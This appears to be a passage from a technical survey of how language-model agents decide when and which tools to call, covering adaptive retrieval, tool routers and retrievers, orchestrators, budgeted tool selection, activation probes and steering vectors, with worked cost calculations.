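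When a score exceeds the threshold, DRAGIN cuts the text at that token, searches and lets the model continue. It needs access to the model's attention weights, so it doesn't work with closed models. Su and colleagues report that DRAGIN beat FLARE and other methods on four datasets with Llama 2 and Vicuna models. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *IntrAgent* (2026).

### Splitting a question when the score is in the middle

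With a single confidence threshold, a system handles a question the model can partly answer the same way as one it can't answer at all. Self-DC uses two thresholds. The system searches when the model's confidence is below the lower one. If confidence is above the upper one, the model writes a background passage from memory and answers from it. When confidence falls between the two, the model splits the question into parts, and the system applies the same rule to each part.

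For example, whether the US president in 2024 was the same person as in 2018 depends on who held the office in each year. A model whose training data ended in 2023 needs to search only for the 2024 president. To prevent endless splitting, the system searches if a question yields only one part or if it has already split three times.

Wang and colleagues tested Self-DC on 500 questions about events after the models' training data ended. Many of the questions also required older facts. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, which also judged the answers.

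| Method | Searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0 | 46.4% |
| Searches once per question | 500 | 55.4% |
| Self-DC with stated confidence | 78 | 53.8% |
| Self-DC with token probabilities | 468 | 56.4% |
| IRCoT, which alternates searching and reasoning | About 1,500 | 64.6% |

Wang and colleagues prefer token probabilities because they gave higher accuracy. But that version saved only 6% of the searches, and it answered five more questions correctly than searching every time, a lead of one point. The version with stated confidence saved 84% of the searches and lost eight correct answers. For a developer who pays for each search, stated confidence was the better choice here, though it is the cruder signal. Not all of the benefit comes from the confidence scores, because splitting questions and writing background passages can also change the answers. Both steps take extra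 model runs, which the search count doesn't include.

The thresholds did not carry over between models. For stated confidence, Wang and colleagues centred the middle band on 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 0.6 for GPT-4o mini. They chose these values for this dataset using 50 questions, and describe the choice as "extremely tricky". A developer who copied the first setting to the second model would have made it split or search far more often.

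### Uncertainty measures need, not utility

All of these signals estimate whether the model will fail without the tool, but not r or h, which describe what the tool will do. The rule p > c/g includes neither, so it works well for a reliable calculator but badly for a search engine that returns misleading pages.

In the test by Wu and colleagues with GPT-OSS-120B, search moved 44% of the answers that needed help to a higher band and 32% of the others to a lower one. Using these shares as r and h puts the threshold for searching at 0.32 / (0.44 + 0.32) = 0.42, even when searching is free. This figure is only rough, because the bands are not the same as right and wrong answers. But a harness that searched whenever the model had a 30% chance of failing would probably have lowered the average score.

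Even a reliable tool helps little if the model uses it badly. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a calculator for word problems with large numbers. When the model decided whether to call it, it did so on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02. With calls capped at 20% of the problems, it scored 0.14. The model needed help with most of these problems, so a perfect estimate of need would have led to calls that made its answers worse.

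The errors can be systematic when the facts a model doesn't know are also hard to find online. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of getting the founding year of a village bakery wrong, but a search would fix only 10% of those errors. At the shop's prices, and if searches never spoil a correct answer, searching loses about 5 cents on average. For a well-documented company, the model might have a 40% chance of being wrong and a search might fix 95% of its errors, so searching gains 9 cents on average. If a harness ranked the questions by uncertainty and had only one search left, it would use it on the bakery.

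A developer can partly correct for this by measuring r and h separately for each kind of question. If search fixes 90% of failures on prices and spoils 2% of correct answers, the shop's threshold for prices is 0.24. If search fixes 40% of failures on definitions and spoils 20% of correct answers, the threshold for definitions is 0.67. Both rates are averages for a kind of question, so the harness will still search for some prices that no page lists.

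## Routers and retrievers that choose tools for the model

A developer can also move decisions about tools from the main model to a separate component, often a much smaller model. This router may decide whether the main model receives any search results, which tools it can choose from, or which of several models or agents does the work.

| | Whether to use a tool | Which tools to list | Which model or agent does the work |
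|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The request | The request, or a search query, and the tool descriptions | The request, the available models and tools, and often the results so far |
| Output | For example, no search, one search or several | A short list, such as five tools out of 4,000 | A model or agent, often with instructions and tools |
| Training labels | The simplest option that gave a right answer | Requests paired with the tools they need | Scores for finished attempts, often including their cost |
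| Error the main model cannot undo | Withholding a search it needed | Leaving a tool it needed off the list | Sending a problem to a model that cannot solve it |

Listing an irrelevant tool is usually a less serious error than omitting a needed one, because the model can ignore an extra tool but cannot call one it doesn't have. The extra tool's description still uses tokens and can affect the answer, as Paturi and colleagues found.

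### No search, one search or several

Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, built an early router that decides whether to search. Before the main model answers a question, a small classifier puts the question in one of three classes:

- A: the main model answers from memory.
- B: the system retrieves documents once, and the main model answers from them.
- C: the main model alternates between retrieving and reasoning, because the answer combines facts from several documents.

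The classifier is T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. The researchers had the main model answer each training question in all three ways, then labeled the question with the simplest way that gave the right answer. When all three failed, they labeled the question B if it came from a dataset whose questions usually need one document, and C if it came from one whose questions usually need several.

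The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on six datasets, three of each type. Time is relative to retrieving once.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.3% | 0.71 |
| Always retrieve once | 45.3% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.0% | 1.46 |
| Always retrieve in several steps | 49.7% | 3.33 |
| Perfect classifier | 58.6% | 1.03 |

Adaptive-RAG scored within a point of the most thorough strategy and took less than half the time. It also beat the score of about 46.1% that a system would get by choosing at random between one retrieval and several, while taking the same time on average. With two open models, FLAN-T5 with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the same calculation gives Adaptive-RAG a lead of only 1.6 and 0.7 points, respectively.

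With the 3-billion-parameter model, the classifier classified 54.5% of the questions correctly. It correctly identified only 31% of those that needed no retrieval and sent the rest to search, which wastes time but may do no other harm. Of the questions that needed several retrievals, it sent 31% to a single retrieval and 3% to none, and the main model could not start further retrievals.

Training and test questions came from the same six datasets, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the datasets. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model got the same scores with Adaptive-RAG as it did when it always retrieved once, so the classifier had apparently put every question in class B. The benefit would probably be smaller for a developer whose users ask less predictable questions.

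The classifier can run on very little compute. A version with 60 million parameters was right 53.5% of the time, only a percentage point less than the large one.

### Finding a few tools among thousands

When there are too many tools to list in every prompt, a tool retriever picks a few for each request. It usually compares embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors:

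1. The retriever computes and stores an embedding of each tool's description in advance.
2. When a request arrives, it computes an embedding of the request.
3. It ranks the tools by how similar their embeddings are to that of the request.
4. The harness gives the main model the highest-ranked tools, perhaps the top five.

*ToolLLM* (2023), which introduced the ToolBench collection, trained a neural retriever to recommend tools from more than 16,000.

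The most important measure of a retriever is recall, the share of the needed tools that it lists. According to *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024), the list typically has fewer than 10 tools out of thousands, yet it should include every tool the task requires. If a task needs three tools and the list has only two, recall is 67% but the agent still can't finish the task.

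The same paper warns that extra details in a request can mislead a similarity search. For example, given the request "I'm baking a cake for Saturday, will my parcel of candles arrive by then?", the search might rank a recipe tool above the parcel tracker. The paper's solution is to have a language model first turn the request into search queries.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer tool search, in which the main model searches for tools while it works. In Anthropic's version, described in *Tool search tool*, the model starts with a search tool and any tools the developer has chosen to keep loaded. Each search returns three to five tools from a catalogue of up to 10,000. The two built-in searches compare text instead of embeddings. One matches patterns of characters, and the other uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Developers can replace either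 with an embedding search.

OpenAI's version, described in *Tool search*, shows the model more at the start. The model sees the name and description of each searchable function, or only of the group it belongs to, and loads the remaining details when it needs them.

With tool search, the model can try another query if the results don't fit, so it can recover from a failed search more easily than with a retriever that runs once. But the model needs some indication that a suitable tool might exist, so Anthropic suggests describing the available tool categories in the system prompt.

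The token savings can be large. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a set of more than 50 tools takes up about 77,000 tokens of context before any work begins, and tool search reduces this to 8,700. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with tools from 36 servers and found that tool search cut total token use by 47% with the same accuracy. This saving is probably smaller than Anthropic's because the total includes the tokens the model used to do the tasks. *Smart Tool Selection* (Tzolov, 2025) reports savings of 34–64% for the software framework Spring AI.

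A short list of tools can also help the model choose. Anthropic says Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 available. In its internal tests with large tool collections, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures measure the model's final accuracy, not how often the search found the right tool. Arcade reports that Anthropic's tool search found the right tool only about 60% of the time in a test with 4,000 tools. Arcade sells software for running tools, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is unsolved.

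### How missed tools add up

Even a retriever with high recall will often miss a needed tool during a long task. If a task has ten steps that each need a different tool, and the retriever finds each tool 95% of the time, the chance that it finds all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Recall per step | No misses in 3 steps | No misses in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
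| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% |

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a retriever may repeatedly miss the same badly described tool. Tasks that need that tool would then nearly always fail and other tasks would rarely be affected, so more than 60% of tasks would probably have no miss.

Tool search also has two advantages not reflected in the table. Tools the model has found stay available, so a ten-step task that uses three tools needs only three successful searches. The model can also search again. If a second search finds half the tools the first one missed, recall per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of completing ten steps without a miss rises to 78%.

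### Small models that direct larger ones

An orchestrator divides a task among other models and tools. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator chooses a model for each assignment and gives that model an instruction, context, and a set of tools it may use.

A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to act as the router, but it may choose badly. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 passed most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which is expensive.

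They therefore used GRPO to train an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters. At each step, it reads the request and the results so far, then calls a basic tool such as web search, a model that specialises in code or mathematics, or a general model such as GPT-5. Only successful attempts earn a reward, which is a sum of scores for correctness, cost, speed and the use of particular tools, weighted by the user's preferences.

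Each score runs from 0 to 1 within a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose only correctness and cost count, with weights of 1 and 0.5. If some attempts in the group fail, the reward for a correct answer is 1.5 if it was the cheapest attempt and 1 if it was the most expensive. If all the attempts succeed, correctness no longer distinguishes them, so only cost affects the reward.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, the orchestrator scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On τ²-bench and FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning, it beat GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost. The orchestrator could call GPT-5 and did so in about 40% of the steps on τ²-bench. The results therefore show that a small model can learn when a large one is worth paying for, but they don't show that it can replace the large one.

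A newer orchestrator, described in *E³-Orch* (2026), also learned to choose differently for different tasks. It divided its calls between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the cheap model's share rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. By the end of training, the orchestrator needed about 27 steps per task, compared with 36 for one trained with standard GRPO.

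Some orchestrators plan every tool call before running any, so a mistake early in the plan can spoil later steps. *AgentOrch* (2026) found that letting models revise their plans consistently improved the plans. Training on complete plans also raised plan accuracy by an average of 12.18 percentage points across five models.

### Choosing tools on a budget

Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Composition of Agents*, choose an agent's tools once for a whole type of task instead of for each request. They treat this as a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items:

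choose the set S that maximises p(S), with total cost(S) ≤ B

Here p(S) is the agent's success rate with the tools in S, and B is the budget. Because nobody knows a tool's value in advance, their system tests the tools before it buys them:

1. A language model breaks the task description into up to six skills, rates the importance of each from 1 to 10 and writes test questions.
2. An embedding search finds ten candidate tools for each skill.
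3. The agent tries the candidates on the test questions. A tool's value is the total importance of the skills it helps with that the system hasn't yet covered.
4. The system buys a tool if its value per dollar reaches a threshold, which rises as the money runs out.

The threshold is

(L/e) × (Ue/L)ᶻ

where z is the fraction of the budget already spent, L and U are lower and upper bounds on value per dollar, and e is about 2.718. It rises from L/e at the start to U when the budget is gone.

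Suppose the budget is $30, tools cost between $3 and $8, and the importance ratings add up to 30. The system sets L to 1/8 (0.125) and U to 30/3 (10). After it has spent $15, the threshold is 0.68. A $5 tool that covers a skill of importance 8 has a value of 1.6 per dollar, so the system buys it. After it has spent $24, the threshold is 3.4, so it doesn't buy the same tool even though it has $6 left.

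In a test with 120 tools, an embedding search alone failed to select web search for the GAIA benchmark, although many of the benchmark's questions depend on it. The embedding search matched the skill "Web Browsing" to a tool that reads an article but can't search for one. The full system tested the candidate tools and chose a paid web search, Wikipedia and a search of research papers.

Yuan and colleagues also used the system to pick agents for a team from a collection of 117, and report that it raised the success rate from 37% to 87%. However, the researchers had added decoys whose descriptions resembled those of useful agents but that lacked the tools to do the work. Testing quickly exposes such decoys, so a company whose agents all work should expect a smaller gain. The tests take 10 to 30 minutes. The system also tries each component separately, so it can't discover that two of them are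 useful only together.

### When a router pays for itself

A router that withholds unneeded calls is worth using when

calls saved × price per call > cost of the router + value of the answers lost

In the shop from the previous section, a search costs 10 cents and a correct answer is worth 50 cents. The shop currently searches for all 1,000 of its daily requests, although 600 don't need it. A router that costs half a cent per request skips the search for 500 of those 600, but also for 40 of the 400 that need one. A search would have produced a correct answer for 32 of those 40.

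- The shop saves 540 searches, worth $54.
- It pays $5 for the router.
- It loses 32 correct answers, worth $16.

The router therefore saves the shop a net $33 a day. If a search cost only 2 cents, the router would save $10.80 on searches, but the shop would lose $10.20 a day overall. The break-even price is about 3.9 cents per search. At the original price of 10 cents, the shop would also lose money if each lost answer cost it more than about $1.53, as it might when the agent approves refunds.

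The results for Adaptive-RAG with GPT-3.5 Turbo allow a similar calculation, with time in place of money. The unit is the time taken to answer one question with a single retrieval. Per 1,000 questions, the router gives about 7 fewer correct answers than always retrieving in several steps, but saves 1,870 units. It is therefore the better choice unless a developer would accept more than about 256 extra units for one more correct answer. Compared with never retrieving, the router gives 47 more correct answers and takes 750 more units, or about 16 for each additional correct answer. Adaptive-RAG is the best of the four strategies for developers who would accept between 16 and 256 extra units for one more correct answer.

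### What the router cannot see

A router that reads only the request has to predict whether the main model can answer correctly without retrieval. Without retrieval, the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model answered 16% of Jeong and colleagues' questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44%. At least 28% of the questions therefore needed retrieval for FLAN-T5 but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although their wording was the same.

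Jeong and colleagues took most of their labels from the main model's results, so their classifier could learn which kinds of question that model usually gets right. But it is hard to tell from a question's wording whether the model can recall a particular fact, which may be why the classifier identified so few of the questions that needed no retrieval.

A router may also lack information from earlier in the conversation. If a customer asks "And how much is the blue one?", the price may already be in an earlier search result, but a router that reads only the latest message would search again. A router that runs only at the start misses needs that appear later, as does a single check of the model's uncertainty. An orchestrator that chooses again after every result can respond to those needs, but it has to run at every step.

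### When tools or models change

As with fine-tuning, a new main model may need new labels. For Adaptive-RAG, each main model answered 400 questions from each of six datasets in three ways, for a total of 7,200 answers per model.

Adding a tool to an embedding retriever requires only one new vector. But the new tool may compete with similar tools for a place on the retrieved list, and the developer may then have to rewrite their descriptions. Anthropic recommends monitoring which tools Claude finds. Yuan and colleagues' system would have to repeat its tests when a tool changes, because the old results may no longer apply.

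Su and colleagues tried to make their orchestrator less dependent on particular tools by varying the available tools and their prices during training. They report that the orchestrator also works well with tools it didn't see in training. A new model added as a tool still needs a description, which a language model writes after seeing how the new model handled ten sample tasks.

A better main model can also make an orchestrator unnecessary. The orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 39.8% without tools and 52.1% with them. The orchestrator might score higher if it could call GPT-5.4, but the developer would have to test whether it still saved enough money to be worth running.

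## Reading and steering the decision inside the model's activations

The main model's activations may show whether it can answer a question from what it learned in training, because it computes them with the weights that store that information. A router that receives only the question's text doesn't have this information. Researchers have used activations to predict whether the model needs a tool and to change how often it calls one.

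Each layer of Qwen3-4B computes a vector of 2,560 numbers for every token of the prompt. The vectors at the last token matter most here because the model uses them to choose the first token of its reply.

### Training a probe for need

Sun and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the six models they tested on When2Tool:

1. They labelled 900 training tasks 1 if the model failed them without tools and 0 if it solved them.
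2. The researchers ran the model over each prompt once and saved the vectors at the last token, before the model had written anything.
3. They joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector, x. For Qwen3-4B, x has 94,720 numbers.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in x.

The regression multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score z, and turns z into a probability that the model needs a tool:

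p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Because the regression has about 100 times as many weights as training tasks, it could fit the labels by coincidence. Sun and colleagues therefore penalised large weights and tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

They report AUROC, the share of pairs in which the probe scores a task that needs a tool above one that doesn't. Suppose the probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three tasks that need a tool, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that don't. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, all but the pair scored 0.4 and 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chen, de Melo and colleagues also used AUROC to evaluate uncertainty signals.

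| Model | AUROC, all tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 |

The probes classified 85–89% of the tasks correctly. This accuracy is less impressive for Qwen3-1.7B, which fails roughly three quarters of the benchmark's tasks without tools, so a probe that always predicted a need for tools would be right about three quarters of the time. Probes trained on only 90 tasks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.81, as did probes that read a single layer from the middle of the model.

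### What the probe may be responding to

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already have the information to tell when they need a tool but fail to use it, which would explain the overuse of tools the researchers measured under ordinary prompts.

A probe can also succeed without detecting anything like self-knowledge. The activations contain information about the task, such as whether it involves a custom cipher or very long numbers, so a probe could learn which kinds of task the model usually fails rather than whether the model can solve a particular task. The scores within each difficulty level do not rule this out, because each level mixes 15 kinds of task.

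In one of three experiments that bear on this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B to separate easy tasks from hard ones, regardless of which the model could solve. They used each probe to control the model. At about 0.46 calls per task, accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. The need probe's labels, which were based on the model's own failures, therefore helped a little, although the difficulty probe also had fewer training tasks. They acknowledge that the result does not show that the need probe is independent of surface cues.

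In another experiment, they trained probes on three of the five kinds of task in each category and tested them on all five. Control was about as good as with the full training set, but most of the test tasks were of kinds the probes had seen in training.

The hardest test used six sets of ordinary factual questions. The probe trained on When2Tool reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.80 on them, compared with 0.95 on the benchmark. Probes trained on questions from the same sets reached 0.64 to 0.84. The signal therefore exists outside the benchmark but is much weaker. When2Tool's hard factual tasks use invented names, which are probably easier to recognise as unknown than real facts the model doesn't know.

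### Why need is easier to estimate than utility

Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of estimator on the hidden state of the last token. A latent need estimator predicts whether the model will score too low without the tool, and a latent utility estimator predicts whether calling the tool will raise the score. Both are small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than logistic regression can. When at most K calls are allowed, the researchers rank the questions by the estimator's confidence and call the tool for the top K.

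The need estimators generally predicted need more accurately than the models' own reports did. They also improved average scores under a limited budget for all six open models, with both web search and a calculator. The utility estimators did not predict utility reliably.

Part of the reason is that utility depends on what the tool will return. When GPT-OSS-120B reads "Sky Blue", no one can tell from its activations that the search engine will return pages about football clubs. Utility labels may also be noisier, since each depends on two scores instead of one.

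*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) describes an earlier method, MeCo, which also reads a signal from the model's internal representations to decide when to call a tool. MeCo does not fine-tune the model.

### From a reading to a decision: Probe-and-Prefill

A probe only produces a number, so the developer needs a way to make the model act on it. In Sun and colleagues' proposed method, Probe-and-Prefill, the software writes the first sentence of the model's reply. If p is below a threshold τ, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then writes the rest of the reply, which is usually consistent with that sentence.

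For most tests, Sun and colleagues halve z before computing p, which makes the probabilities less extreme. A task with z = −2 then gets p = 0.27. At τ = 0.1, the model receives the sentence in favour of a tool, and at τ = 0.5 it receives the sentence against, so raising τ reduces calls. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the reported results match the description here.) The probe adds less than a millisecond, because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

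Sun and colleagues call the sentence a soft prefill, a suggestion that the model can ignore. In a hard prefill, the software writes the opening characters of a tool call or final answer, so the model has to continue in that format. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, calls per task.

| Model and prefill | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, soft | 91.1% (0.98) | 88.5% (0.58) | 74.7% (0.29) |
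| Qwen3-4B, hard | 91.6% (0.99) | 81.7% (0.53) | 49.0% (0.09) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, soft | 88.4% (1.32) | 88.3% (1.28) | 89.2% (1.25) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, hard | 79.0% (1.60) | 56.0% (0.81) | 33.9% (0.16) |

With Qwen3-4B, changing the threshold adjusts how often the model uses tools. The soft prefill is more accurate than the hard prefill at most thresholds, partly because the model can still choose differently when the probe is wrong and partly because it can work through a problem before answering. A hard prefill for a direct answer makes the model answer immediately.

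With the soft prefill, Llama-3.3-70B behaved almost the same at every threshold. It still did better than with no prefill, when it scored 83.1% and made 1.95 calls per task. The probe's decisions change greatly between τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, so they can't have caused this improvement. Starting the reply with either sentence may have been enough to stop some of the model's repeated calls.

Probe-and-Prefill can also correct underuse of tools. On the three-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 35% more tool calls with it at τ = 0.1, and accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.1%.

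### Building a steering vector

Steering changes the model's activations instead of the text. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that makes a model more or less likely to call any tool.

They gave each model a search engine, a calculator and a Python tool, with a prompt that allowed but did not require tool use. They ran each model on a few thousand questions about obscure facts, school-level mathematics, word sorting and date calculations. For each question, they recorded the probability that the reply would open with the special token that starts a tool call, which requires no labels or generated answers.

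The high group contains the 10% of each question type with the highest probability, and the low group contains the 10% with the lowest. The steering vector v is the high group's average activation minus the low group's, at the last token of the prompt in one layer.

A simple model shows why this might isolate the inclination to call. Suppose each activation is a sum of three parts:

h = c + t·d + e

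Here c is what all the prompts have in common, d is the direction that represents calling, t is how strongly this question leans towards a call, and e is everything else about the question. If the groups are large and cover the same topics, the average of e is about the same in both. Subtracting one average from the other then removes c and e and leaves

v = (t_high − t_low)·d

The result points along d. The researchers picked questions within each type because, if one group were mostly arithmetic and the other mostly trivia, v would also contain the difference between those types.

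To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to the activation at every token in that layer:

h′ = h + αv

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the high group averages (3, 1) while the low group averages (1, 2). Subtracting the low average from the high one gives v = (2, −1). Adding αv changes an activation of (1.5, 2) to (3.5, 1) at α = 1 and to (−0.5, 3) at α = −1. Setting α to 1 moves every activation by the distance between the two averages.

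The effect of steering depends on the layer where it is applied. In Qwen3-4B, steering had little effect before layer 7 and was strongest and most regular in layers 21 to 24. It became erratic in later layers. At layer 27, for example, steering at α = −4 suppressed tool calls less than steering at α = −2.

### Turning the call rate up and down

Chen and colleagues tested five models on 600 questions. Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of the questions, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters called one on 83%. With steering at α = −2, none of the five models called a tool. At α = 2, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 82% of the questions, and the other four models started a call on every question.

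The vector changes whether a model calls a tool, but which tool it picks depends on the model's existing tendencies. The added calls mostly went to the right tool. With α = 2, Qwen3-4B used search for all of its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99% of its calls on mathematics, and Python for 90% of its calls on words and dates. Without steering, it had called a tool only on mathematics questions, so there was little earlier behaviour to preserve on the other two types. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely chose Python at any steering strength and sent most of the word and date questions to search or the calculator.

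As α increased, Qwen3-4B's new searches were concentrated on entities with few Wikipedia page views, which the model is less likely to know. Every question received the same vector, so something else in the activations must have made the model search for obscure entities first. However, page views are only a rough guide to whether the model needs to search, since it may know some obscure facts and lack some popular ones.

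Chen and colleagues tested the vector on six tools that weren't used to build it: translation, weather, unit conversion, email, database queries and share prices. At α = −2, the log-probability of starting a call fell by 20.1 to 26.8. A fall of 20 divides the probability by almost 500 million. For five of the six tools, the log-probability fell further than with a vector built from that tool's own questions and scaled to the same length. This is good evidence that the vector can suppress calls to other tools, but it doesn't show how often positive steering would induce correct calls to them.

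Steering can also change which tool a model selects. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows this by adding a direction to the model's activations. A developer might want to control both how often a model calls tools and which one it chooses, since more calls are of little use if they go to the wrong tool.

### Clamping and ablation

Adding αv shifts every activation by the same amount but keeps the differences between questions. Chen and colleagues also tried two interventions that remove those differences. Let v̂ be v scaled to a length of 1. The projection h·v̂ measures how far an activation lies along the direction. Clamping sets the projection to the same value k for every question:

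h′ = h + (k − h·v̂)v̂

Ablation sets k to 0, which removes the direction altogether. In the two-number example, it turns (1.5, 2) into (1.1, 2.2), which has no component along (2, −1).

The table shows the call rate on 150 questions. The clamp values are in standard deviations from the model's usual average projection.

| Intervention | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 37% |
| Clamp at −2 | 1% | 1% |
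| Clamp at the average | 3% | 61% |
| Clamp at +2 | 11% | 100% |
| Clamp at +3 | 16% | 100% |
| Ablation | 11% | 90% |

Removing a tool-calling direction increases calls because the average projection onto it is negative in both models. Setting the projection to zero therefore pushes most activations towards a call.

Clamping controlled Gemma 4 over its full range but raised Qwen3-4B's call rate to only 16%, compared with 82% when the researchers added the vector. They suggest that the decision also depends on information specific to each question, which clamping discards. The clamps may also not have pushed far enough, since a setting of α = 2 moves an activation by twice the distance between the high and low groups, which may be well over three standard deviations.

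In a further test, ablating this direction raised Gemma 4's search rate from 95% to 99% for obscure entities and from 69% to 97% for popular ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction carries the signal separating known from unknown questions. But the gap between obscure and popular entities must narrow whenever a model searches almost every time, whatever the cause. A clamp that produced an intermediate search rate would be a better test.

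### Steering at the headings of a reply

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to steer an agent repeatedly during a task. They told the model to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". They built a vector for each tool from 60 worked examples that GPT-4o wrote. Each vector is the average activation at the "Reasoning" headings minus the average at the tool's headings. Adding the vector when the model starts a new heading pushes it towards reasoning and away from the tool. Ablating the direction removes that push.

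The tests used the mathematics, time and intention tasks from Qian and colleagues' SMART benchmark. The table gives accuracy and tool calls per question.

| Model | Mathematics: baseline | Mathematics: vector added | Time: baseline | Time: vector added | Time: direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.3% (3.90) | 11.8% (0.56) | 49% (1.67) | 39% (1.12) | 40% (2.92) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% (1.93) | 48.3% (0.35) | 56% (2.05) | 45% (1.50) | 44% (3.87) |
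| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.0% (2.35) | 43.5% (0.52) | 59% (1.19) | 47% (1.20) | 45% (1.87) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 76.0% (1.55) | 65.4% (0.13) | 62% (1.73) | 49% (1.48) | 51% (3.20) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.5% (3.53) | 63.2% (0.82) | 63% (2.08) | 49% (1.90) | 48% (2.99) |

In mathematics, adding the vector cut tool calls by 77% to 92%. Four of the models lost between 1.5 and 4.3 points of accuracy, but Mistral Small lost 10.6.

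Something other than the number of searches must have caused most of the accuracy loss on questions about time. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the intervention suppressing searches that the models needed, but Mistral Nemo lost 12 points without making fewer calls. For every model, accuracy was within two points of the same level whether the intervention reduced searches or increased them.

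Steering may itself harm performance by disturbing activations that the model also uses for other purposes. The change of prompt may also be a cause. The baseline figures are identical to those that Qian and colleagues published for a prompt without the special headings, so the comparison mixes the effect of steering with the effect of the new format. In a separate mathematics test, where Llama 3.1 8B used the headings both with and without steering, steering reduced tool calls from 3.15 to 0.23 per question, while accuracy fell only from 50.8% to 49.5%.

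Chen and colleagues also checked whether the vector just blocks the word "Code". It still removed 55% to 92% of calls when the heading had a different name, such as "Execute" or "Compute". When the model wrote its steps in JSON, a structured data format, the same vector removed 64% of calls with almost no loss of accuracy. A vector built from JSON examples removed 73% of calls when the model used JSON, but accuracy fell from 33% to 1% because many of the replies were malformed.

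### A call vector that other features hold back

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how the decision forms by writing pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but replies in prose when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision, and used 300 to study the mechanism and 200 to test it.

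They located the decision with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. When they copied the layer-24 activation at the last prompt token from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run, the model called a tool every time. They averaged the difference between the two kinds of run at that point to get a call vector.

The next table shows how often this vector reversed the model's decision in other settings.

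| Setting | No call before, call after adding the vector | Call before, no call after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Customer-service conversations from τ²-bench | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Requests with no instruction verb | – | 93.1% |

The first two rows come from short prompts with the same structure as the original pairs, and Gong and colleagues adjusted the vector's length for each new type of tool. The τ²-bench conversations are closer to real use, with thousands of tokens of history and 16 to 43 tools. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of those decisions, so the effect is specific to the call vector. But nearly two thirds of the calls still happened after the call vector was removed.

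The researchers removed parts of the prompt to find out where the vector comes from. With the full prompt, the model had an 85% probability of starting a call when the request was neutrally worded and a 0.4% probability when it asked for analysis. Without the template that shows the model how to format a call, both probabilities fell to almost zero. With the template alone, both rose above 99%. The template therefore creates a strong tendency to call, and the tool descriptions make that tendency depend on the request.

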